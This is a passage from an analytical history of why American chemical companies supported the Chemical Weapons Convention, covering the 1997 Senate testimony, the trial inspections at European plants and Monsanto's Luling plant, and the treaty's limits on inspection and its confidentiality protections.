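An older trade motive was the hope of looser export controls. American companies needed licences to export many dual-use chemicals, and some of the American rules went beyond those of other countries. The American rules covered equipment, technical data and licensed processes as well as chemicals. Dow complained that they made it harder to supply customers and to share technology with its own subsidiaries. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the treaty might eventually lead to looser controls on trade between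 members, which would give the industry a strong incentive to support it. Carpenter had told the Senate committee much the same thing.

The timing is plausible for 1987 but not for 1978, because Western governments only began to coordinate their controls in 1985. The reward was also uncertain and distant. The office warned in 1993 that restrictive controls could easily last another decade. By 1997 Webber was praising American export controls as the toughest in the world and insisting that his industry supported them. This is weak evidence that companies had stopped wanting relief, because his opponents were quoting Carpenter's remark as a sign of greed and Webber could hardly have agreed with it in front of them.

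### Equal burdens on foreign rivals

On 14 April 1997 CMA's board wrote to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, to ask for ratification. The 41 signatories, who included senior executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Shell Chemical, argued that the treaty "requires other nations to do what the United States is already doing". The next day Webber told the committee that the treaty would apply American standards abroad.

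The Office of Technology Assessment had earlier reported a similar argument. Companies wanted the costs of inspection to fall fairly on all member states, so that compliance didn't put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The argument also fits the June 1991 proposal, which would have spread inspections over many more countries.

Fairness is an incomplete explanation of why companies wanted a treaty. Without a treaty, no company in the world has an inspection burden, so companies are already equal in that respect. The argument works only if they start from unequal positions, as American companies did under their own country's export controls. It therefore depends on the previous explanation and applies to the same period. Fairness does explain quite well what kind of treaty the companies wanted once they expected to get one.

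Opponents also appealed to fairness. Paul Eisman of Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, complained in a letter to the committee that the treaty burdened honest companies while Libya, Iraq, Syria and North Korea stayed out. Those countries mattered for security, but the American industry's more serious competitors were Germany, Britain and Japan, which had all signed.

Another possible explanation is that large producers welcomed inspections because they would hurt smaller American competitors more. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, the former defence secretary, as saying that big companies cope so much better with regulation that it acts as a barrier to smaller ones. None of the witnesses offered evidence that CMA's members had thought this way. Biden credited the industry with helping to obtain thresholds and exemptions that protected small businesses, which counts against this explanation.

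### Long experience of environmental regulation

By the early 1990s American chemical companies were reporting to the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace safety regulator, the census and hundreds of state and local agencies. CMA told the Office of Technology Assessment that the industry had spent about $4.9 billion complying with environmental rules in 1992. At one manufacturer with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time supplying regulators with data. Every chemical plant already filed an annual inventory of its use and release of 317 toxic chemicals.

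One more form added little to all this. The largest companies told the office that they expected no significant increase in staff or costs, and Carpenter called the added expense "incremental".

Companies couldn't just reuse their environmental reports for the treaty, though. Environmental rules left out some of the chemicals on the treaty's lists, and some rules had higher reporting thresholds or covered only manufacturers, while the treaty also covered certain users. The treaty's deadlines were shorter, and American law barred the government from sharing the environmental data with an international body. Companies would therefore have to adapt their accounting systems, which would be much easier for firms with large compliance departments.

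This explanation can't be tied to a specific date, because regulation built up gradually. Much of it was still new in 1978, and by 1987 companies had far more practice with it. But being used to inspectors only makes another inspection less annoying. It doesn't give companies a reason to want one. Nor did it help with the main fear, because someone checking for nerve agents has to understand the chemistry, while a safety inspector looks at guard rails and emissions.

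### Large and small firms at the 1997 hearing

The hearing of 15 April 1997 was meant to show how the treaty would affect American business. Helms chaired it, and Webber remarked that he was outnumbered. The witness list therefore can't show how many companies supported or opposed the treaty, but the testimony is good evidence of what different kinds of companies had to lose.

Webber spoke for almost 200 companies, a third of them with sales under $100 million a year. He said that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and inspection, and that most belonged to CMA members. The association was therefore supporting inspections that would fall mainly on its own members.

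Ralph Johnson, a vice president of Dixie Chemical in Texas, gave the most careful account of the opposing case. Dixie had about 200 employees and made specialty organic chemicals. None were on the treaty's schedules, but the company would have to declare itself as a producer of other organic chemicals. Johnson didn't think the declaration form was unduly burdensome. Based on visits from the Environmental Protection Agency, he estimated that an inspection would cost up to perhaps $50,000, but the cost was not his main objection.

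Johnson's main objection was that inspections would expose Dixie's know-how. A large company that makes ethylene or polyethylene uses processes that anyone can read about or license. It competes on the size and location of its plants and the price of its raw materials, advantages an inspector can't take. Dixie made small batches by methods it had developed itself. Johnson said an inspector who watched one of its reactors would learn the temperatures, pressures, catalysts, ingredients and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its advantage in that product.

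Johnson was defending his employer, but his argument doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. The Office of Technology Assessment had described the same division between makers of commodity chemicals, which compete mainly on price and run their plants continuously, and makers of specialty chemicals, which invest heavily in research and usually work in batches. The United States had about 230 custom manufacturers, generally with fewer than 100 employees and annual sales below $40 million. They changed products frequently, so they would have to amend their declarations more often, and they had few people to fill in the forms.

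Dixie had about a 1 in 100 chance of a routine inspection each year. The administration expected about 1,800 American sites in Dixie's group and about 100 that made Schedule 3 chemicals, and the treaty allowed at most 20 routine inspections a year across both groups. Officials didn't expect any visits to Dixie's group in the first three years.

Wayne Spears, who owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings, knew much less about the treaty. He had heard of it from a senator. His company used acetone and some resins, he had no idea what he would have to report, and he said that the uncertainty had made him hold back an expansion that would have created at least 200 jobs. Biden replied, after Spears had left, that the company wouldn't face inspection at all. (That was right for routine inspections. A challenge inspection could in principle go anywhere.)

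Kevin Kearns represented the United States Business and Industrial Council, which had more than 1,000 member companies, mostly family-owned. He objected to the treaty first on grounds of national interest and only then of cost. He warned that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000.

Both ends of that range seem to come from the 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, but they describe different things. The $10,000 was one chemical company's estimate of its staff time for a trial inspection. The $500,000 was the top of a Defense Department estimate for large, complex sites doing highly secret work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft, and the office suspected it was too high. Kearns also mentioned inspections of up to 84 hours, which is the limit for a challenge inspection. A reader of his testimony could easily conclude that a paint factory might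 face a routine inspection costing $500,000, but neither source supports that.

Eisman's company expected to spend as much as $500,000 a year on reporting at its three refineries, because it handled chlorine, sulphur, sulphuric acid, ammonia and similar substances. None of those would have needed a declaration, because none is a scheduled chemical or organic. Eisman admitted that his company didn't thoroughly understand the treaty.

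Sterling Chemicals appeared on both sides. Its president, Robert Roten, wrote to Helms that preparing for and getting through an inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000, and that giving foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to process data was unacceptable. J. Virgil Waggoner had just signed CMA's letter, which lists him as Sterling's president too. The two men may have disagreed, or a signature on an association's letter may be weak evidence of what a company wants.

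The treaty had support among small firms as well as large ones. The White House working group's *Industry, business support CWC* listed among the supporters the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, rather like Dixie. The association had been following the treaty for years, and a member of its staff had reviewed the 1993 congressional study. Many other small firms had not been following the treaty at all, as the poor turnout at the government's 1993 seminars had suggested.

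So the industry seems to have been divided in two ways. Specialty producers had more to lose than commodity producers, however well they understood the treaty. And companies like Spears's, which had no association or lawyer to explain it, tended to assume the worst. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

### When a firm gains from inspection

The commercial motives fit into a simple inequality. A company does better with inspection than without it if

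T + I + R > C + p × L

Here T is the profit from trade that the treaty protects or opens up, I is the value of a better public image, and R is the gain from having rivals under the same constraints. On the other side, C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that an inspection leaks a valuable secret, and L is the loss if it does. All are yearly. The table uses invented numbers for a large producer with $5 billion in sales and a small specialty firm with $40 million.

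| Per year | Large producer | Small specialty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Trade (T) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Image (I) | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Rivals' constraint (R) | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total gain** | **$2,300,000** | **$10,000** |
| Compliance (C) | $300,000 | $2,500 |
| Chance of a leak (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss from a leak (L) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
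| **Total cost** | **$500,000** | **$22,500** |

The large producer's expected gains far exceed its expected losses, and it would still benefit at any chance of a leak below 1 in 10. The small firm has an expected net loss, even though it is ten times less likely to lose a secret. It makes no scheduled chemicals, so it has no trade in them to protect, and few people outside the business have heard of it, so a better image is worth little. A $20 million loss is also half its annual sales and might put it out of business, so it has reason to worry more than the expected loss suggests.

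Whether the small firm gains from the treaty depends heavily on p. The table assumes a 1 in 100 chance of a visit and a 1 in 10 chance that a visit leaks the secret. If better rules cut the chance of a leak to 1 in 100, the expected loss falls to $2,000 and the firm gains from the treaty. If the chance of a leak stays at 1 in 10 but the owner believes that inspectors will come every year, he will calculate an expected loss of $2 million and lobby his senator against the treaty.

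The inequality also shows how the industry's support could continue while its reasons changed. In 1978 no inspections were expected, so C and p were close to zero and a small gain in image was enough. By 1987 inspections were likely and the costs were real, but a better image was worth more after Bhopal, and CMA could use its place in the talks to lower p. In 1997 the trade penalties added to T for the first time.

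But nobody has measured I or R for any chemical company, and the formula can fit almost any decision if the values are chosen freely. It also leaves out the reason Webber gave the Senate, that the treaty was the right thing to do. Some executives may have supported it for that reason.

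## What trial inspections of working plants showed

When CMA committed to the treaty in October 1987, it could only guess how likely an inspector was to leak a valuable secret. In the summer of 1988, the committee negotiating the treaty in Geneva proposed that interested governments rehearse inspections at working plants and report what happened.

These trial inspections were meant mainly to test the "rolling text", the draft treaty that, as Bernauer explains, negotiators had been revising since 1984. Governments wanted to know whether inspectors who followed its rules could tell that a civilian plant wasn't making weapons, and how much a company would have to reveal in the process.

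By the end of 1991 at least eight countries had held trial inspections. West Germany and France held theirs in February and March 1989. On 23 June the chairman of the consultations on the trials issued what he called a final report, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989), but trials continued for at least two more years. The Conference on Disarmament had a report from Egypt by early 1990. Austria's *Report on a national trial inspection* (1990) followed in June, Switzerland's *National trial inspection* (1990) in July, and New Zealand's report in February 1991. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) mentions four British trials at military sites. The United States had held five trials by May 1992.

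### What a plant can give away

The Office of Technology Assessment found that a chemical company's advantage often comes from small things, such as a better catalyst, the order in which ingredients enter the reactor, or a slight change of pressure at a key step. A skilled chemical engineer might work out some of these details by looking at the pipes and vessels, though an untrained visitor would learn little from them. The table lists the main ways secrets can leak, with precautions that the office described.

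| What the inspector sees | What a competitor could learn | What the plant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers and container labels | The raw materials, their purity and who supplies them | Put tape over the label or turn the container round |
| Instrument panels | The exact temperature and pressure of a process | Cover the panel, though this may interfere with production |
| Residue from a valve or seal | What else the plant makes with the same equipment | Have samples tested on site, and only for chemicals the treaty covers |
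| Piping and instrument diagrams | Together with a look at the plant, some of the flow and process conditions | Keep the diagrams locked up at the site |
| Plant records | Customers and process details | Keep separate records for treaty chemicals and screen out what inspectors don't need |

The office thought records were arguably the greatest risk. A production log may show months of readings, while a gauge shows only the current one. Keeping separate records for inspectors helps only up to a point, because they may insist on seeing the rest to check that the company divided the records honestly.

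### Trials in Europe

The West German trial took place on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made about 100 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical, in short runs, and made about 30 other products the rest of the time. Five inspectors, acting for an imaginary international authority, had visited on 24 January to agree on the rules. They completed the inspection in one day, according to the report published by the Conference on Disarmament (1989).

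The company let inspectors read confidential production figures and site plans, but these had to stay locked up at the plant. It withheld the temperature, pressure, additives and reaction time, since these wouldn't help inspectors check the declaration. Staff also covered the supplier's name on purchase records and the customers' names on sales records, where only the countries of destination were left visible.

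Chemical analysis could have exposed the process, so the inspectors limited what they looked for. They tested individual samples only for the declared chemical and its main ingredient. Then they mixed the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds, none of which should have been there according to the management. Sarin contains phosphorus, and mustard contains sulphur and chlorine, so a mixture without those elements can't contain either agent. The inspectors could rule out such weapons without learning the recipe. (This wouldn't work at a plant that uses phosphorus or chlorine for lawful products, as many pesticide makers do.)

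The inspectors found no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals and confirmed the declared quantities. West German officials called the trial a success. The check on quantities had worked because a large company's purchase, production and sales records depend on one another and are hard to falsify together, but the officials warned that this didn't hold for smaller firms or isolated plants. They also admitted that the product would have been easier to trace with customers' names, which were kept secret.

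France went further in its March 1989 trial by having the plant deliberately divert a small amount of an intermediate product. Three inspectors spent two days at one unit of the multi-purpose plant, and the exercise treated that unit's product as a Schedule 2 chemical. The inspectors noticed the diversion, which the plant explained as an undeclared sale. The French officials thought it had been relatively easy to detect, but that a company which systematically diverted chemicals and kept a second set of books might escape detection. The trial didn't test for secret production elsewhere on the site.

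The French took strict precautions against leaks. The inspectors signed a promise of secrecy, wrote only in notebooks with numbered pages, and gave these back each evening. No documents left the plant, and a plant representative checked any communication with the outside world. A separate team of four helped the inspectors and also watched for threats to confidentiality.

The sampling was less thorough. The plant's laboratory was too busy to analyse samples in time, so the inspectors took only air samples, which one inspector had analysed elsewhere afterwards. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's time on the exercise. That is a lot of time for a two-day inspection, although much of it went into planning a first attempt.

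Some European trials dealt with military rather than commercial secrets. Greco reports that Britain let inspectors see a random selection of places at the four military sites in its trials. The British government concluded that inspectors could effectively check even a site that stored nuclear weapons without learning its secrets. Greco also cites trials, including the one described in the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), that found modern instruments could protect sensitive information at ammunition depots.

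In the West German and French industrial trials, companies satisfied the inspectors without revealing their customers or the most sensitive process details, though nobody on either inspection team was trying to steal secrets.

### The American trials and the spy at Luling

In the second American trial, which the United States reported to Geneva in June 1990, the host company installed a locked container for the documents and drawings that inspectors would need on later visits, much as in the European trials. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures left the site. Inspectors could still remember confidential information, and the next trial tested how much they might retain.

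The third American trial took place at Monsanto's agricultural chemicals plant in Luling, Louisiana. The United States submitted the report, CD/1100, in August 1991. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who didn't know how the plant worked, and his task was to find out how much useful proprietary information he could collect. He worked out enough about the production process from the equipment and plant records to save a competitor significant development time and money.

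The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case. The engineer could spend two and a half days spying, had no regular inspection duties, and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team. A real inspector would have to steal secrets while carrying out a full day of inspection work with an escort watching.

The test gave Monsanto's engineer ample time and light supervision, but a real spy might be better prepared and so learn more. An industrial security expert told the office that an inspector intent on spying would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. The engineer had no such knowledge of Luling, although he presumably knew something about how his employer worked.

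The office also doesn't specify how much the engineer learned from seeing the plant and how much from reading its records. If he learned most of it from the records, screening them would have stopped him. If he could deduce the process from the equipment, the company would have had to cover it or keep him away from it. Either way, the result supports the fear that Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical later expressed to the Senate.

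Scientists used the same trial to test whether samples of soil, water and air could identify the process inside a building, and how far from the building they could collect them. *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the design (NTI-3 stands for the third national trial inspection). The researchers chose three substances to look for: isopropylamine in the air, an ingredient of the painkiller acetaminophen, and an intermediate in the production of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. If sampling works at a distance, inspectors may need to see less of the plant itself. But a competitor could also collect soil near a plant without joining an inspection team.

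The Luling trial was also partly a test of less intrusive inspection. Greco lists the Luling report as one of two from American trials of a step-by-step method that East Germany had proposed for challenge inspections. Under this method, inspectors begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results give them reason to.

### The chance of meeting a spy

The trial at Luling gives some idea of what a spy on an inspection team could learn, but not how often a team would include one. To use invented numbers, if one team in 50 included a spy, and a spy got something valuable half the time, a secret would leak in 1 visit in 100. In the earlier example, that rate was low enough for the small specialty firm to gain from the treaty. If one team in five included a spy, a secret would leak in 1 visit in 10, and the firm would be worse off with the treaty.

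The Office of Technology Assessment thought few companies or governments would try to place a spy among the inspectors. They would have to get him onto the team that visited the right plant, and he would have to know what to look for and where to find it. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing a current or former employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

Leaks could also happen without a plot. An inspector might come across something valuable and sell it to a former employer, or inspectors might give away secrets by talking shop among themselves. This risk is hard to avoid because the people best qualified to inspect a chemical plant are also best able to understand its secrets. The treaty's rules on choosing and disciplining inspectors are meant to reduce it.

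Chemical companies already had plenty of experience with espionage. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia manufacturer, spent more than five years tracing the theft of a latex paint formula to an Australian competitor. Competitors flew over plants, especially during construction, to see their layout. A study commissioned by CMA found that many chemical companies obtained rivals' environmental compliance reports under false pretences, using law firms or consultants as anonymous go-betweens.

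The office also cited a 1992 survey by a committee of the American Society for Industrial Security. The committee sent questionnaires to 5,000 companies in many industries and got 246 replies, 11 of them from chemical companies.

| Finding | Chemical companies | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attempts to steal business secrets | 8 of 11 (73%) | 49% |
| Incidents involving current or former employees | 37% | 58% |
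| Incidents involving foreign firms or governments | 35% | Not given |

The eight chemical companies reported 21 incidents. Six of these cost them $86.25 million in total, an average of about $14 million each, which is not far below the hypothetical $20 million loss in the earlier example. The companies gave no cost for the other 15, and the survey didn't include an explanation of how they had calculated the costs of the six.

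These figures are weak evidence of how common espionage was. Fewer than 5 per cent of the companies replied, and as the office acknowledged, those with a theft to report had more reason to reply. Eleven companies are also too few to represent an industry. The percentages for the chemical incidents don't match any whole number out of 21, so some incidents may have been left out of the calculation. The survey does show that some companies were losing valuable secrets before any treaty inspector had visited them.

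The office concluded from this that inspections would probably add only slightly to the industry's exposure to foreign spying. The conclusion is reasonable for the industry as a whole but may not hold for every company. A small firm with loyal staff and an obscure process may never have attracted a thief, so an inspection could be its first serious risk. The office itself thought that seeing the equipment alone might reveal the one process such a firm depends on.

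Opponents of ratification drew the opposite conclusion from the trials. The National Center's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that companies "stand to lose confidential business information" if the American trials were any guide, but didn't identify a particular trial. Luling supports this warning if a spy is already on the team, but it can't be used to predict how often companies would lose secrets, because the organisers put the spy there themselves. The second trial, in which the sensitive documents stayed on site, is evidence against the warning.

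### Willing hosts and a small sample

The trials had unusually favourable conditions. The hosts had agreed to take part, knew when the inspectors were coming and had time to decide what to hide. In the French trial the inspectors were fellow citizens, and most were public servants under oath. French officials acknowledged that the atmosphere was nothing like a real inspection. Greco notes that several trial reports described cooperation between inspectors and hosts as fundamental to protecting secrets. A company that distrusted its inspectors, or a government with something to hide, might cooperate less readily.

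The choice of plants was also a problem. Companies that feared inspection most were probably the least likely to volunteer. The West German and French plants stood in large industrial complexes, and Luling belonged to one of the country's biggest chemical companies, so we can learn little from these trials about a firm with 100 employees and no lawyers. Even a trial that seemed to protect every secret couldn't prove that it had, because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a theft might go unnoticed for years, until a competitor began selling a similar product more cheaply.

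Governments first proposed the trials in 1988, a year after CMA committed itself to the treaty, so the trials can't explain that decision. They help explain why CMA's support lasted. By August 1991 Monsanto knew from its own engineer that a determined inspector could take valuable information from Luling. Yet Monsanto's Will Carpenter kept working for the treaty, and the company still backed ratification in 1997. Monsanto must have expected real inspections to be better controlled than the test, or thought the treaty was worth the risk.

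## Limits on inspection and protection of trade secrets in the Convention

The Convention gives real inspectors less freedom than Monsanto gave its engineer at Luling. It sets how much warning a plant gets, how long the team may stay and what it may take away. Most of these rules are in the Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A shorter Confidentiality Annex covers how a company's secrets are handled after the inspection. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annexes bind states as fully as the articles do.

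The official OPCW text lists the changes to the treaty up to 2020. Apart from the correction of some errors in 1994, none affected the rules for inspecting Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, for challenge inspections or for confidentiality. The wording is therefore good evidence of what companies had obtained by the end of the negotiations, though it can't show who asked for each clause.

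### Warning, time on site and the annual cap

For routine visits to Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, riskier chemicals mean less warning and a longer stay.

| Plant | Warning | Longest stay | Routine inspections of one site per year | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for the first visit, 24 hours for later ones | Set in the facility agreement | The OPCW decides | American regulations |
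| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | At most 2 | Part VII, paragraphs 22, 29 and 30 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most 2 | Part VIII, paragraphs 15, 24 and 25 |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most 2 | Part IX, paragraphs 12, 20 and 21 |

The Schedule 1 figures come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the official collection of American government rules. Those figures are measured from the team's arrival in the country, while the others are measured from its arrival at the plant.

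Five days' warning gives a company enough time to cover its instrument panels, lock up its drawings and brief its staff. A company making illegal chemicals could use the same time to stop production and clean the equipment.

Inspectors may stay past the time limit only if the inspected state agrees. The 24-hour limit gives a firm like Dixie Chemical real protection, since Monsanto's engineer had two and a half days to work out the process at Luling. A Schedule 2 plant gets less protection from its 96-hour limit, which is longer than the Luling test. The limit of two visits a year doesn't cover challenge inspections.

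Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants also share a national cap. Paragraph 16 of Part VIII and paragraph 13 of Part IX set it in the same words. If a state declares N sites of these two kinds, the number of routine inspections it can receive at them in a year is at most

the smaller of 3 + 0.05 × N and 20

A state with 100 declared sites can receive up to 3 + 5 = 8 inspections. For a state with 1,000 sites, the formula gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the limit of 20 applies instead. The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites, and declaring more sites than that does not increase the number of inspections a state can receive.

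| Declared sites | 3 plus 5 per cent | Cap | Average time between visits to a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 50 years |
| 1,900 | 98 | 20 | 95 years |

The last row uses the number of sites the American administration expected in 1997. The averages assume that the OPCW carries out every inspection the cap allows and spreads its visits evenly. In practice, selection is weighted, and some declared sites produce too little to be subject to inspection, so inspectors would visit the others somewhat more often.

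The cap helps the largest chemical industries most. A plant in a country with 20 declared sites can expect a visit 19 times as often as an American plant. This is an odd result for companies that wanted their foreign rivals to bear equal burdens, although the rivals that worried them most were in other countries with large industries. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) repeats the treaty's limit of 20.

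The cap also makes inspection a weaker deterrent. In the country with 1,000 sites, a plant has a 2 per cent chance of a visit each year. If it secretly made weapons for ten years, the chance of at least one routine visit would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

### Photographs, samples and the choice of inspectors

Under paragraph 48 of Part II, which contains the general rules, representatives of the state or the plant take any photographs the inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy. These representatives also take the samples, unless both sides have agreed in advance that the inspectors may do it. Inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment. Government representatives may observe the whole inspection, sit in on interviews with staff and object to questions they think irrelevant.

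Samples put trade secrets at particular risk because analysing a few millilitres in a laboratory can reveal far more than a visual inspection. Paragraph 53 therefore requires analysis on site where possible, and paragraph 54 lets the inspected state keep part of every sample. If the inspectors find something suspicious, the company can have the retained portion tested.

The inspectors can still send samples to outside laboratories if they think it necessary. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, they need the inspected state's consent to do this, under paragraph 22 of Part VIII and paragraph 19 of Part IX. Part VII doesn't require this consent for Schedule 2 plants, where sampling is a standard part of inspections. So an ink maker that uses thiodiglycol has less control over its samples than a firm that makes only unlisted chemicals.

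A government can also refuse particular inspectors. The Technical Secretariat sends each member state a list of proposed names, with nationalities, qualifications and professional experience. The state has 30 days to reject anyone on the list and doesn't have to give a reason. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. This is useful for keeping out a chemist who used to work for a competitor of the inspected company.

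A state can use its right to refuse inspectors only before the OPCW announces an inspection. The announcement names the members of the team, and paragraph 5 of Part II forbids the state to remove any of them after that. A company that recognises a name 48 hours before the visit is therefore too late to have that person excluded. Its government would have had to check the full list beforehand and know which backgrounds worried which companies. If a state refuses so many inspectors that the OPCW runs short, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, refers the matter to the Executive Council.

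### Facility agreements

A facility agreement lets a state and the OPCW settle many of these details for a particular site before a dispute arises. Under paragraphs 17 and 24 of Part VII, inspectors work on a draft during their first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, and the two sides must conclude the agreement within 90 days of that visit unless both think it unnecessary. The agreement specifies how frequent and thorough inspections will be. The Confidentiality Annex also requires it to settle which areas inspectors may enter, how sampling will work, which records they may see and where confidential papers will be kept.

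A model facility agreement in the US Code of Federal Regulations has an attachment on procedures for photography, and the inspected state can ask to include its own rules for controlling information.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the agreement as one between the US government and the OPCW about a specific site. The company doesn't sign it, so a company with a sensitive process depends on officials to understand what is sensitive about it. The agreement also binds the plant, because in a challenge inspection, paragraph 51 of Part X entitles inspectors to unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets.

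Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants have no facility agreement unless their government requests one. Inspections last at most 24 hours and come perhaps once in several decades, so negotiating an agreement would be worthwhile for few sites.

### Managed access and the secret catalyst

Managed access lets a site withhold something sensitive if it answers the inspectors' question in another way. The rules are in Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), which covers challenge inspections. Under paragraph 48, the inspected side may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off instrument displays. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to a yes-or-no answer on whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present.

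Other measures limit where inspectors go. The site may ask them to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

In return, paragraph 42 requires the state to make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

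Suppose a plant turns a common feedstock into a plastics additive, using a catalyst that no competitor has. The mixture in the reactor contains the catalyst, so the company doesn't want anyone to sample it. Instead, it offers the inspectors samples from the line that feeds the reactor and the line that carries the product away. The inspectors test both for scheduled chemicals and find none. If the company also lets them compare the records of what went in and what came out, and the amounts match, they can conclude, without learning what happens inside the reactor, that the company is probably using it as declared.

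The two samples show only what has passed through the lines recently. Inspectors who suspect that the reactor made something else last month might ask for residue from a seal or a sample from the waste system, again with a yes-or-no test. A yes-or-no test of the reactor mixture itself would be more direct. But an instrument that can detect a nerve agent may also be able to identify a catalyst, so the company would have to trust the software or the person reading the screen to keep the catalyst secret.

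The company could refuse every alternative, and the treaty doesn't let inspectors open a valve themselves. They would record the unresolved question in their report, and the Director-General would have to raise it with the government and then, if the doubt remained, with the Executive Council. The state would come under suspicion because one of its companies was protecting a secret, and it would probably press the company to resolve the question.

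Negotiators wrote these rules for challenge inspections but also applied them to some routine ones. Paragraph 17 of Part IX gives states a right to manage access to the plants that make other organic chemicals. Part VII applies the rules more narrowly, to parts of a Schedule 2 site outside the declared plant, and only where no facility agreement exists. The firms that feared for their know-how, like Dixie, thus got the clearest right to hide it from inspectors. Paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex also lets a state take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality during any inspection, as long as it still demonstrates that it is obeying the treaty.

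### The Confidentiality Annex

Even a careful plant operator has to reveal some information during an inspection. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) governs how that information is handled.

The first safeguard is to limit the information collected. Paragraph 1 restricts the OPCW to the minimum it needs, and paragraph 8 forbids inspectors to record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to the treaty. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant, as they did in the West German trial. As far as possible, the Technical Secretariat must store information in a form that doesn't identify the site it came from.

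Information counts as confidential whenever the state that supplied it says so. A government can therefore protect anything a company asks it to protect, without convincing the OPCW that the secret is valuable. Paragraph 2 also requires a system for classifying information by sensitivity, which the OPCW (1997) set out in its *Policy on Confidentiality* that May, within about a month of the treaty taking effect. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), a guide for National Authorities, explains that the level depends partly on how much harm disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage someone else could gain, so a catalyst recipe ought to rank high.

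Within the OPCW, only people who need a piece of information for their work may see it. Each post has a written description of the access it carries. A state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

Paragraph 7 forbids staff to disclose what they learned "even after termination of their functions", and sets no end date. Paragraph 9 also requires them to sign individual secrecy agreements covering their employment and the following five years. A former inspector who sold details of a process in the sixth year would still violate paragraph 7, but the signed agreement would have expired. That could matter to a specialty chemical firm, because a good process may earn money for much longer than five years.

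If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must promptly investigate, and must discipline any staff member who broke the rules. Prosecuting an inspector is harder, because inspectors have the immunity of diplomats while they are in the inspected country and keep it afterwards for their official acts. A court might well decide that selling a trade secret isn't an official act. The Director-General may waive the immunity for serious breaches, but doesn't have to.

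The annex creates a commission for the settlement of disputes related to confidentiality, which considers breaches involving both a member state and the OPCW. The Conference, the assembly of all member states, appoints the commission. Governments worked out such details before the treaty took effect through the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which included rules for the disputes commission in the draft confidentiality policy. The annex gives a company no right to bring a case, so the company would have to persuade its government to act.

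Member states can also see some of what companies declare to the OPCW. Under paragraph 11 of Part VII, any member state can request a list of Schedule 2 sites that gives each site's owner, address, main activities and the names of its declared chemicals. The list omits production capacity, quantities and the countries that buy the product, all of which would be more useful to a competitor. Governments that receive confidential information must respect its classification, but the annex sets no penalty for those that don't.

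### Trade secrets and military secrets in the text

The Office of Technology Assessment credited the industry's Geneva forum with several limits on intrusion and protections for business information. This is most plausible for the routine inspection rules, because a 24-hour limit or a veto on sending samples off-site mostly helps civilian plants. Even on these rules, the industry may have had allies, since the American government had military sites to protect and governments that had to help pay for the OPCW had a reason to want a cap on the number of visits.

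Managed access probably reflects military concerns more than the chemical industry's, because Part X settles the governments' long dispute over sensitive installations. Paragraph 41 protects national security more strongly than commercial property. A state has the right to take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security. For commercial property, it must allow the greatest possible access, taking into account any constitutional duties on property rights and searches, so the protection varies with the country's constitution.

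The measures listed in paragraph 48, such as covering equipment and logging off computers, apply to confidential information of either kind. Chemical companies seem to have gained a good deal from a method that governments wanted for their own laboratories and bases.

The Confidentiality Annex also has a mixed origin. Its first paragraph applies to both civil and military sites, and such rules weren't new. Greco's 1991 study of confidentiality in the draft Convention began with how earlier agreements had handled it, including nuclear safeguards and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Diplomats already knew such protections from other treaties, which must have made them easier for the chemical associations to obtain.

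### What the industry did not get

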